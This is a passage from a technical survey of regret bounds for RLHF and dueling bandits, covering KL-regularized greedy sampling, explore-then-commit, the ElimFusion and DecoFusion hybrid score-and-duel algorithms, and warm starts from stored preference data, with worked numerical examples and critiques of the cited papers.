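If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with a reward linear in d features, the regret over T trajectory pairs is of order

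$$\sqrt{(1+g)\,\kappa\,d^3\,T}$$

up to logarithms. The number κ is large when some duels are almost certain, since those provide little information. At a utility difference of 5, for example, it is about 150. The algorithm also relies on a training method that finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward function.

The number of batches is at most of order d log T. With d = 10 features, T = 10,000 trajectory pairs, and g and the remaining constants set to one, the bound is about 100 batches.

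An algorithm that uses few batches may still need many queries. In the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of T queries to keep its regret at order √T. But on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the version with selected pairs performed best of the three tested and used far fewer queries. The simulator's reward function provided the preferences.

### Why greedy sampling can be enough

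A bandit learner that always chooses the arm that looks best can get stuck on a worse one. If the best arm happens to perform poorly early on, the learner stops choosing it and never collects the data that would correct its estimate. Most algorithms therefore explore deliberately, for instance by giving uncertain arms a bonus.

The penalty in RLHF makes this less necessary, for two reasons. The first is that it keeps any answer from becoming much rarer than under the reference model. Wu and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best model's probability of giving any answer is within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference model's. An answer whose reward is underestimated therefore keeps appearing, and new preferences can correct the estimate.

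The penalty also reduces the effect of small errors in the estimated rewards. With the penalty, the objective is curved around its maximum, where the best model is a mixture of answers, so an error lowers the objective by only about the square of the error. After t comparisons, the squared error is of order 1/t, so the total loss over T steps is of order log T. Without the penalty, the loss at each step can be proportional to the error itself, which is of order 1/√t, so the total can be of order √T. Over a million steps, 1/t sums to about 14 and 1/√t to about 2,000.

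Wu and colleagues' greedy algorithm draws one answer from the model that is best under the current estimate and one from the reference model. It then updates the estimate with the new preference. If the true reward function is one of N candidates, its regret is of order

$$e^{1/\beta}\,D\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where D measures how many comparisons can still be surprising after the learner has seen the earlier ones. A similar bound holds for preferences without any underlying reward.

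Under a strong penalty, even one fixed dataset works well. With Bradley-Terry preferences, the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best objective value is of order

$$\frac{e^{2/\beta}\,C}{\beta\,\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

where C is the dataset's coverage of the reference model. This doesn't contradict the 1/ε² in Kim and colleagues' lower bound, because their ε is a distance between models, and the loss grows with its square. The exponential is the price of poor coverage again, because a strong penalty keeps the new model close to the old answers.

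Developers use weak penalties, with β typically between 0.01 and 0.1 according to Kim and colleagues, which makes the factor e^(1/β) large. It is 2.7 for β = 1, about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and a number with 44 digits for β = 0.01. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than methods with a bonus, but they used six possible answers and β = 1, where theory predicts little difficulty.

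### Switching once or after every comparison

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, avoid the exponential by assuming good coverage from the start. They give the learner an exploration policy whose answers vary in every direction of the feature space. C_min measures how much the answers vary in the direction where they vary least, so here a larger value is better. With d features, C_min is at most 1/d.

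The preference model allows cycles, so there may be no best answer. The probability that one answer beats another depends on the features of both through a d × d matrix of rank at most 2r. The learner looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats after both are penalized. A mixture's regret is how far its result against its strongest opponent falls below one half.

Lee and colleagues analyse two simple algorithms. Greedy sampling updates after every comparison and matches an answer from its current best mixture against one from the exploration policy. Explore-then-commit uses the exploration policy for both answers during the first T₀ steps, computes a mixture from the results, and never changes it again. The table leaves out constants that depend on the link function and, except for (log T)², logarithms:

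| | Greedy sampling | Explore-then-commit |
|---|---|---|
| Model updates | T | 1 |
| Regret using the penalty | $\dfrac{d^4(\log T)^2}{\beta\,C_{\min}}$ | $\dfrac{1}{C_{\min}^2}\sqrt{\dfrac{rT}{\beta}}$ |
| Regret for any penalty | $\dfrac{d^2\sqrt T}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}}$ | $\dfrac{r^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{C_{\min}^{4/3}}$ |

The √T regret for explore-then-commit comes from balancing exploration against later errors. Exploring for T₀ steps adds regret of order T₀. Each later step adds regret proportional to the squared error, which is of order 1/T₀, so the remaining steps add order T/T₀ in total. The two amounts are equal when T₀ is about √T. If the regret per step is proportional to the error itself, the best T₀ is about T^(2/3), and the total regret grows at the same rate as for two batches of numeric rewards.

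Greedy sampling eventually has a smaller bound than explore-then-commit, but this can take a very large number of comparisons. With ten features, C_min = 0.1, r = 1, β = 1, δ = 0.05 and the remaining constants set to one, it takes about 50 billion. Explore-then-commit benefits from the low rank of the matrix, which the greedy algorithm ignores. These are upper bounds, so the greedy algorithm may do much better in practice, but they are no reason to update after every comparison when people provide the preferences.

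### When exploration is still necessary

A learner can miss a good answer for a very long time when the penalty is weak and coverage is not guaranteed. Li and Yan show that even algorithms with an exploration bonus can fail because they compare the wrong pairs.

In one example, answer X has reward 1, and answers Y and Z have reward 0. An earlier algorithm, VPO, gives a bonus for uncertainty relative to a fixed comparison policy, which here usually chooses X. If X doesn't appear in the first pair, Y and Z both look promising because VPO hasn't compared them with X. VPO then samples both answers in each pair from a model that strongly favours Y and Z. Comparing Y and Z doesn't show how either compares with X, so the uncertainty remains. With probability at least 0.16, VPO loses at least 0.5 per step for the first e^(r_max/β)/2 steps, where r_max is the largest possible reward. For r_max = 1,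 that is about 11,000 steps with β = 0.1 and 243 million with β = 0.05.

Always comparing new answers with the reference model's can also keep the learner from finding out which new answer is best. Suppose the reference model nearly always gives a terrible answer, and two rare answers are both far better. Each of them beats the terrible one in almost every comparison, so the learner can't tell which of the two is better. Li and Yan prove that methods with a bonus can get stuck this way. Wu and colleagues' greedy algorithm also takes its second answer from the reference model, so it would learn just as little from these comparisons.

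Li and Yan's remedy is to compare an answer from the current model with one from the previous model, and to calculate the bonus relative to the current model at each update. As the model improves, so does the opponent. Their regret bound is of order

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

times a polynomial in the number of answers, the largest reward and log T. It assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a reference model that doesn't put far too little weight on answers people clearly prefer. The rate is close to √T for a weak penalty and T^(2/3) for β = 1, so the method is most attractive where greedy sampling has its worst guarantee. But the theorem covers a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, and a bound that grows with the square of that list is of little use for a language model, which can write astronomically many.

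### Counting rounds when the answers change

The theoretical results are hard to compare because they limit different things. For a developer, a round of human judgment means days of waiting, a query means paying an annotator, and a model update means computing time. Without constants and logarithms in the accuracy terms, the methods need the following:

| Method | Rounds of judgment | Queries | Model updates |
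|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy DPO (Kim and colleagues) | log(R/ε) | C or R²/ε² per round | log(R/ε) |
| Two-round design (Kim and colleagues) | 2 | dR²/ε² per round | 2 |
| *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* | d log T | up to T | T |
| Greedy sampling (Wu and colleagues, Lee and colleagues) | T | T | T |
| Explore-then-commit (Lee and colleagues) | 1 | √T | 1 |
| Changing opponents (Li and Yan) | T | T | T |

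The third method reduces waiting for annotators but still trains a new policy for every trajectory pair, which would take far too much computation for a large language model.

Standard dueling bounds are stated in steps on a fixed set of arms, and the batched algorithms repeat each duel many times. A language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so hardly any duel can be repeated with new samples. Theorists avoid this problem by describing answers by their features. Saha and Schapire (2025) cover a continuous range of actions this way in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*. Their regret is of order √(dT) up to logarithmic factors, but this bound is also stated in steps.

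With fixed features, a duel between two old answers can still help predict the result of a duel between two new ones. In practice, training changes both the answers and the network that computes the features. A new model may also produce answers whose appeal depends on something the old features don't capture, such as a confident tone that hides mistakes. Coverage measured with the old features can then look much better than it is, and only new judgments on the new answers would reveal the problem.

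Regret is also a questionable goal for a developer who releases only the final model. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* includes a variant for this case that ignores regret while exploring and needs on the order of κd³/ε² comparisons to find a policy within ε of the best. The variant requires a preference at every step, and combining its guarantee with batches remains an open problem.

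## Rewards and duels in one bandit algorithm, 2025

The training methods in the last section learn from comparisons alone, but people who compare two answers can often grade them as well. In 2025, Wang and colleagues published two bandit algorithms that use both grades and comparisons to keep regret low. At every step, the learner receives a numeric reward for one arm and the result of a duel between a pair of arms. It chooses the arm and the pair separately, so it can collect a reward from a doubtful arm while using a good one in the duel.

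The learner tries to minimise αR^(R) + (1 − α)R^(D), the weighted sum of the two regrets from the opening section. The two are weighted because asking about a poor pair often takes fewer resources than asking for a score of a poor arm. Wang and colleagues describe their work as the first to use both signals together. Xu, Chen and colleagues had already done so in 2019, but they sort arms by a threshold and don't consider regret.

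### One assumption links the signals

The model assumes that, for any two arms, the one with the higher mean reward wins more than half of their duels. It doesn't assume how much more than half, so a reward gap of 0.05 can go with a dueling gap of 0.01 or 0.40. This assumption is much weaker than the linear link of Ailon and colleagues, which fixes every dueling gap at half the reward gap. The weaker assumption rules out cycles but allows violations of strong stochastic transitivity (SST).

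This link is too weak for the learner to convert scores into chances of winning or to average the two signals. It can only transfer the conclusion that an arm isn't the best. Once either signal shows this, the learner no longer needs to score or duel that arm. To transfer more, a model has to make both signals depend on the same unknown parameter, as *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (2026) does.

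The assumption can fail, for example if answer 1 has a mean grade of 0.80 and answer 2 has 0.75, but judges prefer answer 2 in 55% of duels, perhaps because graders reward thoroughness and judges prefer brevity. A learner that drops either answer for both purposes then loses 0.05 per step in one of the signals. With α = 0.5, this adds up to 25,000 over a million steps. Two separate learners, one for each signal, would avoid this loss because each could choose the best answer for its own signal.

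### How much evidence it takes to rule out an arm

Number the arms from best to worst, and treat scores as yes-or-no answers, as Wang and colleagues do. The proof of their lower bound goes as follows:

1. Take a poor arm k and imagine a second problem that differs only in this arm. In the imagined problem, arm k has a slightly higher mean score than arm 1, and it wins slightly more than half of its duels against arms 1 to k − 1. This makes it the best arm.
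2. A good learner must choose arm k rarely in the real problem and almost always in the imagined one. "Rarely" means that the number of times grows more slowly than any power of T.
3. Only scores of arm k and its duels against better arms have different chances in the two problems. Every other answer is useless for telling them apart.
4. The answers are independent, so their likelihoods multiply and the logarithms add up. Evidence from scores and evidence from duels therefore go into the same total.
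5. Suppose the total stays below (1 − ε) log T. Whatever the learner sees in the real problem would then also occur in the imagined one with a probability of at least about $T^{-(1-\varepsilon/2)}$. In that case it would neglect the best arm for almost all T steps. On average, this gives about $T^{\varepsilon/2}$ steps of neglect, which is too many for a good learner.

With $N_k$ for the number of scores of arm k and $M_{k,\ell}$ for the number of its duels against arm ℓ, the result is, up to lower-order terms,

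$$N_k\,\mathrm{kl}(\mu_k,\mu_1)+\sum_{\ell<k}M_{k,\ell}\,\mathrm{kl}\!\left(\nu_{k,\ell},\tfrac12\right)\ \ge\ \log T$$

The function kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how much evidence one yes-or-no answer provides, on average, that the chance of a yes is p rather than q.

In the opening example, answer 2 has a mean grade of 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the best answer, and wins 40% of their duels. Each score provides 0.0074 units of evidence, and each duel provides 0.0201. For a million steps, log T is 13.8, so the learner can rule out answer 2 with about 1,870 scores, about 690 duels, or half of each (about 935 scores and 345 duels).

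### Why one signal per arm is cheapest

Every query also adds regret. A score of arm k adds $\alpha\Delta_k^{(R)}$, and a duel against arm ℓ adds $(1-\alpha)(\Delta_k^{(D)}+\Delta_\ell^{(D)})/2$, where Δ^(R) and Δ^(D) are the reward and dueling gaps. The learner has to collect log T units of evidence from sources that each charge a fixed price per unit, so it should get all of it from the cheapest one. Write $S_k$ for the price through scores and $D_{k,\ell}$ for the price through duels against arm ℓ:

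$$S_k=\frac{\alpha\,\Delta_k^{(R)}}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_k,\mu_1)},\qquad D_{k,\ell}=\frac{1-\alpha}{\mathrm{kl}(\nu_{k,\ell},\tfrac12)}\cdot\frac{\Delta_k^{(D)}+\Delta_\ell^{(D)}}{2}$$

Adding up the poor arms shows that, for large T, the regret is at least about

$$\sum_{k>1}\min\{S_k,\ D_{k,1},\ \dots,\ D_{k,k-1}\}\,\log T$$

Wang and colleagues leave out the 2 in the denominator of the regret term for duels, although their definition of dueling regret requires it. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) includes it in the bound for duels alone. The omission doesn't change the order of the bound, but it can change which signal appears to add less regret. For answer 3 in the opening example, with α = 0.5, the regret term for scores is 0.52, while the term for duels is 0.42 with the 2 and 0.84 without it.

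A simpler version holds if the best arm is the cheapest opponent for every poor arm. The evidence in an answer grows roughly with the square of the gap, so the price of each signal is proportional to its weight divided by the gap. Without constants, the bound becomes

$$\sum_{k>1}\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{\Delta_k^{(R)}},\ \frac{1-\alpha}{\Delta_k^{(D)}}\right\}\log T$$

Suppose α is 0.5 and there are two poor arms, one of which is easy to rule out with duels and the other with scores:

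| Arm | Reward gap | Dueling gap | Price through scores | Price through duels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 10 |

The plan with the lowest regret rules out arm 2 with duels and arm 3 with scores, for a total of (2.5 + 2.5) log T = 5 log T. Two separate learners, one for each signal, would both have to rule out both arms, so their regret would be 25 log T even if each were optimal. Wang and colleagues compare their algorithms with a looser bound for separate learners, which is 100 log T in this example and makes the reduction look like a factor of 20 instead of 5.

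A learner could get about half of the five-fold saving without choosing between signals. It could explore both arms through scores alone, while dueling the arm with the best scores against itself. This takes 12.5 log T, because the learner rules out each arm once instead of twice. Choosing the better signal for each arm then reduces this to 5 log T.

The example is extreme. The best arm beats arm 2 more often than it beats the worse arm 3, so SST fails. With the three graded answers from the opening section, the simplified bound is 6.3 log T, compared with 18 log T for two separate learners and 6.8 log T for exploring through duels alone. Nearly all of the saving over two separate learners comes from ruling out each answer only once.

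The best plan also depends on the weight α. Scores are the better signal for an arm if α is below Δ^(R)/(Δ^(R) + Δ^(D)), which is 0.33 for answer 2 and 0.59 for answer 3. Using different signals for the two answers is worthwhile only if α is between these two values.

### ElimFusion: one list of surviving arms

The simpler of the two algorithms, ElimFusion, runs an elimination algorithm for scores and one for duels, and lets them share a list of surviving arms. After a warm-up in which all pairs duel, it repeats these steps:

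1. It scores the surviving arm with the fewest scores so far.
2. It duels the pair of surviving arms with the fewest duels so far.
3. It drops any arm whose average score is clearly below the highest one, or which has clearly lost to another survivor.
4. When one arm is left, it scores only this arm and duels it against itself.

The margin of error for an average of N scores is $\sqrt{2\log(Kt/\delta)/N}$ after t steps, and the same formula applies to the share of wins in N duels. An arm is clearly worse in scores if its average is below another arm's by more than the sum of their margins. In duels, its share of wins only has to be more than one margin below one half, because one half is a known value with no margin of its own. If the gaps are equal, a duel test therefore needs about a quarter as many answers.

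However, duels for each pair accumulate more slowly than rewards for each arm. With 16 surviving arms, ElimFusion scores each arm once every 16 steps but duels each of the 120 pairs only once every 120 steps. PCOMP has the same weakness, as does a sequential elimination algorithm in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*. Saha and Gaillard report there that they could not remove the extra factor of K with the usual kind of proof.

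ElimFusion's regret is at most of order

$$\sum_{k>1}\frac{\alpha\Delta_k^{(R)}+(1-\alpha)\Delta_k^{(D)}}{\max\left\{(\Delta_k^{(R)})^2,\ (\Delta_k^{(D)})^2/K\right\}}\,\log T$$

The denominator has a maximum because both signals share one list of arms, and an arm leaves the list as soon as either signal rules it out. The numerator contains both gaps because ElimFusion explores the arm through both signals until then. For the two poor arms in the table, the bound is 12.5 log T.

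With more arms, the duels soon stop improving the bound. The dueling gap of arm 2 is four times its reward gap, so with 16 arms the two terms in the maximum are equal, and arm 2 alone contributes 50 log T. This is a worst case in which most of the other arms remain for a long time. When only two arms are left, every duel is between them and the factor of K disappears.

### DecoFusion: two lists that check each other

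To come closer to the lower bound, the learner could estimate which signal adds less regret for each arm and then use only that one. Wang and colleagues call the problem with this plan a "decomposition deadlock". The best existing algorithms keep exploring an arm until the evidence against it, calculated from estimates for all arms, exceeds log t plus a safety margin f(K). A learner that uses only one signal per arm doesn't have these estimates. Exploring every arm through both signals would provide them, but it would also add the regret that using one signal was meant to avoid.

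Suppose duels have already ruled out arm 2, and the learner has only five scores for it, all positive, with an average of 1.0. That average makes arm 2 look like the best arm. The learner measures the evidence against the other arms by comparing them with 1.0, so even the true best arm soon looks poor.

Wang and colleagues' second algorithm, DecoFusion, avoids this by using each signal to decide which arms the other should take seriously. After the same warm-up, it works as follows at each step:

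1. It lists the arms that scores have not ruled out. The arm on this list with the least evidence against it from duels becomes the duel leader.
2. It lists the arms that duels have not ruled out. The arm on this list with the highest average score becomes the score leader.
3. It picks an arm to explore from the arms that neither signal has ruled out, taking each in turn.
4. With probability α²/(α² + (1 − α)²), it explores this arm through a duel and scores the duel leader. Otherwise, it scores the arm it is exploring and duels the score leader against itself.
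5. It updates the evidence from each signal, using only the arms on that signal's list.

In the example, arm 2 isn't on the second list, so its lucky average no longer matters. The dependence is still circular, because the evidence from scores determines which arms count in the evidence from duels, and vice versa. But the learner calculates the evidence at each step using the lists from the previous step. According to the proof, the expected number of steps with a wrong leader stays below a constant that doesn't depend on T.

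DecoFusion chooses the opponent in an exploratory duel using a rule adapted from RMED, the algorithm of Komiyama and colleagues. It picks the duel leader if the leader is ahead of the explored arm in their duels so far, or if no arm on the list is ahead of the explored arm. Otherwise, it picks the arm with the best record against the explored arm.

### Where the threshold comes from

DecoFusion explores every arm through both scores and comparisons, in proportions that depend only on α, until one of the two signals has provided enough evidence. It never determines which signal is more efficient for each arm. Wang and colleagues' summary for general readers inaccurately describes the algorithm as splitting the arms into two groups, one for scores and one for comparisons, but its two lists usually overlap.

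It still comes close to the lower bound, and the squares in the threshold are the reason. Suppose the learner explores an arm L times, with a share β of duels. Leaving out constants, it drops the arm when either L(1 − β)(Δ^(R))² or Lβ(Δ^(D))² reaches log T. The regret is then

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\beta)\Delta^{(R)}+(1-\alpha)\beta\Delta^{(D)}}{\max\left\{(1-\beta)(\Delta^{(R)})^2,\ \beta(\Delta^{(D)})^2\right\}}\,\log T$$

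Now set β = α²/(α² + (1 − α)²) and write a for Δ^(R)/α and b for Δ^(D)/(1 − α). The expression simplifies to

$$\frac{a+b}{\max(a^2,b^2)}\,\log T\ \le\ \frac{2}{\max(a,b)}\,\log T$$

The simplified lower bound for the arm is log T/max(a, b), so DecoFusion is at most a factor of two above it, whatever the gaps are.

Setting the threshold β to α, without the squares, would not achieve this. For example, with α = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.04 and a dueling gap of 0.4, the lower bound is 0.25 log T, because mistakes in scores add little to the regret. With β = 0.01, the regret is 2.7 log T, because even one duel in a hundred explorations adds more regret than all the scores. With the squares, β is about 0.0001 and the regret is 0.28 log T.

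The next table compares the methods on the two earlier examples, in units of log T, with α = 0.5 and constants left out:

| Method | Two poor arms with opposite gaps | Three graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified lower bound | 5 | 6.3 |
| Exploring through duels only | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| DecoFusion | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| ElimFusion | 12.5 | 24.6 |
| Two separate optimal learners | 25 | 18.0 |

A learner that knows duels are the better signal for the graded answers does better with duels alone than DecoFusion does with both signals. DecoFusion protects a learner that doesn't know which signal is better from relying only on the worse one. In the second example, ElimFusion's bound is even higher than that of two separate optimal learners, because it includes regret from both signals and also from duels between poor arms.

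The full bound also contains terms that don't grow with T. One comes from the warm-up, which takes K(K − 1) steps, or 9,900 with a hundred arms. Another is of order $e^{cK-f(K)}$, where c depends on the problem, so the safety margin f(K) has to grow faster than K to keep this term small. But f(K) is also added to log T in the main term. With many arms, the regret may therefore stay far above the simplified bound until T is extremely large.

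### Free exploration

If α is 0, scores don't count towards the regret, and the threshold is also 0. DecoFusion then explores only through scores and always duels the score leader against itself, which adds regret only when the leader isn't the best arm. As scores accumulate, this becomes unlikely so quickly that the expected number of such steps stays finite, and the regret stays bounded as T grows. The regret is also bounded when α is 1, where duels don't count towards it.

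In an ordinary bandit problem, regret grows with log T because the learner has to keep checking poor arms, and each check adds regret. ElimFusion also has regret of order log T when one signal adds no regret, because it keeps exploring through the other.

Free exploration does not always lower regret, however. In one example, two arms have mean scores near one half and a dueling gap of 0.1. If the reward gap is 0.2, the wrong arm leads for roughly 12 steps in total, and the regret is about 1.2. If the reward gap is 0.01, the wrong arm leads for about 5,000 steps, and the regret is around 500. Learning from duels alone would give a regret of only about 34 over a million steps, apart from terms that don't grow with T. With α = 0, DecoFusion can't do this because it never uses duels to learn.

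Constant regret was already known from "decoupled" bandits, although Wang and colleagues call it unique to their model. In these problems, the learner picks one arm whose reward it earns without seeing, and another whose reward it sees without earning. For example, a radio might transmit on one channel while listening on another. *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Decoupled Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2025) credits Avner and colleagues with introducing the problem in 2012 and Rouyer and Seldin with achieving regret of order K/Δ_min, independent of T, in 2020. It achieves the same order with a faster algorithm. All these results require fixed differences between the arms. If an adversary sets the rewards, the regret is still of order √(KT), as in an ordinary bandit problem.

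### When the best arm is the wrong opponent

DecoFusion's main regret term matches the lower bound only if, for each poor arm, the best arm is the opponent that provides evidence at the lowest regret. The algorithm mostly duels against its leader, which is nearly always the best arm, so it incurs unnecessary regret when another opponent would provide the same evidence with less.

Komiyama and colleagues give an example that also satisfies Wang and colleagues' assumption. Arm 1 beats both arm 2 and arm 3 with probability 0.7, and arm 2 beats arm 3 with probability q. If q is 0.9, ruling out arm 3 through duels with arm 1 adds 1.22 log T to the dueling regret. Duels with arm 2 add only 0.54 log T, because they are so one-sided that the learner needs fewer than a quarter as many. But each duel between arms 2 and 3 adds twice as much regret as one between arms 1 and 3, so the advantage disappears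 when q falls below about 0.78.

Cases like this seem to be rare in search data, and they cannot occur under SST. For the six ranking functions of the preprint archive, the best one is the lowest-regret opponent for each of the others, even though the second-best beats one of them by a slightly larger margin than the best does. With 16 ranking functions from a Microsoft dataset, Komiyama and colleagues found occasional exceptions, but the average difference in regret was below 1.2%.

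A variant of RMED estimates each arm's best opponent by occasionally dueling all pairs. Wang and colleagues didn't include this in DecoFusion, and they note that the versions for duels alone only partly solve the problem of finding the best opponent, by assuming that the learner knows T. The learner also doesn't need to find the best opponent for any arm it can rule out with less regret through scores.

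### What the simulations tested

Wang and colleagues ran the main simulation 100 times, with 16 arms, 200,000 steps and α = 0.5. The best arm has a mean score of 0.86, and the other 15 range from 0.80 down to 0.10 in steps of 0.05. The best arm beats the second-best with probability 0.54 and the worst with probability 0.98. The two baselines treat the signals separately. One consists of two elimination algorithms, and the other combines RMED for duels with a similar algorithm for scores.

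DecoFusion had the lowest regret, about 1/41 of ElimFusion's. ElimFusion, which shares a list, improved on separate elimination by 81.3%, but both elimination algorithms still did worse than the other two.

Much of the factor of 41 probably comes from ElimFusion's conservative elimination tests. With the published settings, ElimFusion takes roughly 90,000 steps to drop the second-best arm and scores that arm about 25,000 times in the process, while DecoFusion scores it just under 1,000 times. The extra factor of K plays no role when only two arms remain, so most of this difference must come from ElimFusion's wide margins of error. A sharper elimination rule might reduce the difference considerably.

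The comparison with the stronger baseline is better evidence of the value of combining signals. Without constants, the bounds for this problem are 49 log T for DecoFusion and 80 log T for two separate optimal learners, so in theory DecoFusion's regret should be a little over a third lower. Wang and colleagues also report that DecoFusion had lower dueling regret and lower reward regret than the baselines, so it did not reduce one at the expense of the other.

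Two further sets of simulations use five arms and evenly spaced gaps:

| What varies | Mean scores | Chance that the best arm beats the others |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gaps | 0.9, falling by 0.06, 0.11, 0.16 or 0.21 per arm | 0.53, 0.56, 0.59, 0.62 |
| Dueling gaps | 0.90, 0.84, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66 | above 0.5 by 0.03 to 0.11 more per arm |

Regret generally fell as the gaps grew, but DecoFusion's rose slightly with larger dueling gaps. This is because its warm-up duels incur more regret when those gaps are larger, and they account for much of its small total regret. When Wang and colleagues varied α in the 16-arm problem, DecoFusion's regret was highest at α = 0.5 and fell towards both ends of the range, as the analysis of free exploration predicts.

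None of these problems requires different signals for different arms. In each simulation with α = 0.5, one signal has the larger gap for every arm, so by the simplified bound, exploring with the same signal always gives lower regret. In the 16-arm problem that signal is the scores, and a learner that explored only through scores would have a bound of 30 log T, well below DecoFusion's 49 log T. Wang and colleagues claim in their summary for general readers that both algorithms outperform methods that use just one kind of feedback, but the simulations include no such method.

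The best arm is also the most informative opponent in all of these problems, so the simulations don't show how much DecoFusion loses when it isn't. The simulations also use a much smaller safety margin than the theory requires. The margin, $f(K) = 0.05K^{1.01}$, is 0.8 for 16 arms, compared with a log T of 12.2. This worked well here, but the theorem guarantees few wrong leaders only if f(K) exceeds a multiple of K that depends on the problem.

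The experiments simulated all answers as coin tosses with fixed probabilities, and the scores and duels always agreed on the order of the arms. With human judges, the two signals might favour different arms, and sharing conclusions between them, as both algorithms do, would then do harm. A practical safeguard would be to occasionally duel the arm with the best scores against the arm with the best duel record, although this would add some regret to exploration that otherwise adds none.

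Both algorithms also update after every answer. DecoFusion may change its leaders, its lists and its choice of opponent at each of the 200,000 steps, and its guarantee depends on this. ElimFusion would be easier to run in a few rounds because its plan changes only when it eliminates an arm, as in the batched dueling algorithms of 2022. Each batch could contain a fixed number of scores per arm and duels per pair, but Wang and colleagues neither give a bound for this case nor simulate it.

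## Pooling both signals through a shared utility, 2024 to 2026

ElimFusion and DecoFusion share only one kind of conclusion between scores and duels, that an arm isn't the best. A learner can share more if both signals depend on the same unknown utilities, because every score and duel then improves a single estimate of them. Most models of this type also assume that an arm's utility is x·θ, a linear function of its features x with unknown weights θ.

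### Old preferences for a learner that now receives scores

Developers of language models often have a large set of old comparisons and then collect scores, for example from a single user or an automatic grader. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, show how a bandit learner can start from these comparisons instead of from nothing. The score of an arm with features a is a·θ plus normal noise. The stored duels come from a rater who follows a version of the Bradley-Terry model:

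$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(a-b)\cdot\vartheta\bigr)$$

The rater may not act consistently on their own opinion, and β measures how consistent they are. If two answers differ by 0.1 in utility, a rater with β = 1 prefers the better one 52% of the time, and a rater with β = 10 does so 73% of the time. The rater's opinion may also be wrong, because each of their weights ϑ differs from the true weight in θ by a normal error with standard deviation 1/λ.

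Collecting more duels averages out the first kind of error but not the second, because even unlimited duels reveal only ϑ. If scores have variance 1, knowing ϑ exactly is worth about λ² scores per feature, which is four scores for λ = 2 and 10,000 for λ = 100. When the old preferences come from a general population and the new scores come from a single user, λ describes how typical that user is.

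The algorithm, warmPref-PS, uses posterior sampling:

1. It starts with a prior distribution over θ and updates it with the stored duels.
2. It draws one set of weights at random from the current distribution and chooses the arm that would be best under these weights.
3. It observes the score, updates the distribution and returns to step 2.

The exact distribution is hard to compute. The practical version instead looks for the θ and ϑ that minimise

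$$\frac12\sum_s (R_s-a_s\cdot\theta)^2-\sum_n\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(a_n^+-a_n^-)\cdot\vartheta\bigr)+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,\|\theta-\vartheta\|^2$$

plus a term for the prior. The first sum fits the scores, the second fits the stored duels between a preferred arm a⁺ and a rejected arm a⁻, and the last term ties the two sets of weights together. To imitate a random draw, the algorithm adds noise to the scores, ignores each stored duel with probability one half and shifts the prior at random.

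### How much the stored preferences help

For two arms that look equally good beforehand, Agnihotri and colleagues state that the stored duels identify the better one with probability 1 − ε if their number exceeds

$$\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon-1)}{\beta\times\text{gap}}$$

With a gap of 0.1, β = 10 and ε = 0.05, this is about three duels. But the formula describes a rater who always gives the same answer. A rater with this β and gap prefers the better arm in all three duels only 39% of the time, and a majority vote needs 11 duels to be right 95% of the time. With ten arms that appear equally often in the dataset, the general formula requires about 4,600 duels, even if one repeat per pair were enough.

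The regret bound uses a list of all arms that have won at least one stored duel or never appeared in one. Write f₂ for the limit on the expected length of this list and f₁ for the limit on the probability that the best arm isn't on it. The regret, averaged over the prior, is at most

$$\sqrt{T f_2\left(\ln f_2+f_1\ln\frac{K}{f_1}\right)}+2\sqrt{2\ln K}\;T f_1$$

so the learner behaves as if there were only f₂ arms instead of K. With ten arms and 100 steps, however, f₂ is below ten only if β is above about 25. For a nearly perfect rater, the published formula makes f₂ as small as 2/T, which can't be right. Every stored duel puts its winner on the list, and after enough duels every arm except the worst has won at least once. A large dataset from a nearly perfect rater may well lead to constant regret, as the paper claims, but this argument doesn't prove it.

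The simulations are more encouraging. They use ten arms with four features, 100 steps and, by default, 20 stored duels with β = 10 and λ = 100. The baselines are a version of DPO with random exploration and two posterior sampling methods that ignore the stored duels. Five stored duels from a mediocre rater (β = 5) reduced regret by 25% to 50%. The method also beat the baselines with the wrong β or λ, and with β estimated from the data. However, all the data were synthetic, and each result averages only five runs.

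### Old scores for a learner that now receives duels

In *Learning Across the Gap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) use stored rewards to speed up a dueling bandit and stored preferences to speed up an ordinary bandit. Their new algorithms for the two settings have regret bounds that match or improve on earlier ones. They report clearly better results than their baselines on synthetic and real data.

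Old scores and new duels can complement each other. If grades for the three answers in the opening section have a standard deviation of 0.5, fifty old grades per answer put answer 3 about four standard errors behind the best, so a learner can usually drop it before the first duel. Answer 2 is only half a standard error behind, so the old grades give almost no evidence on whether it is worse than the best. Duels are about four times as efficient as grades for comparing those two answers.

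Stored data can also mislead, because tastes and users change. If an arm has poor old grades, a learner that relies on them never tries the arm again and misses any later improvement. If the learner tries the arm anyway, the old grades no longer reduce exploration. *Online Bandits with (Biased) Offline Data* (2024) shows that no algorithm can use such data to improve on UCB, which ignores the data, unless it knows an upper bound on the difference between old and new rewards. The paper's algorithm, MIN-UCB, takes this bound as an input.

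### One estimate from two kinds of answer

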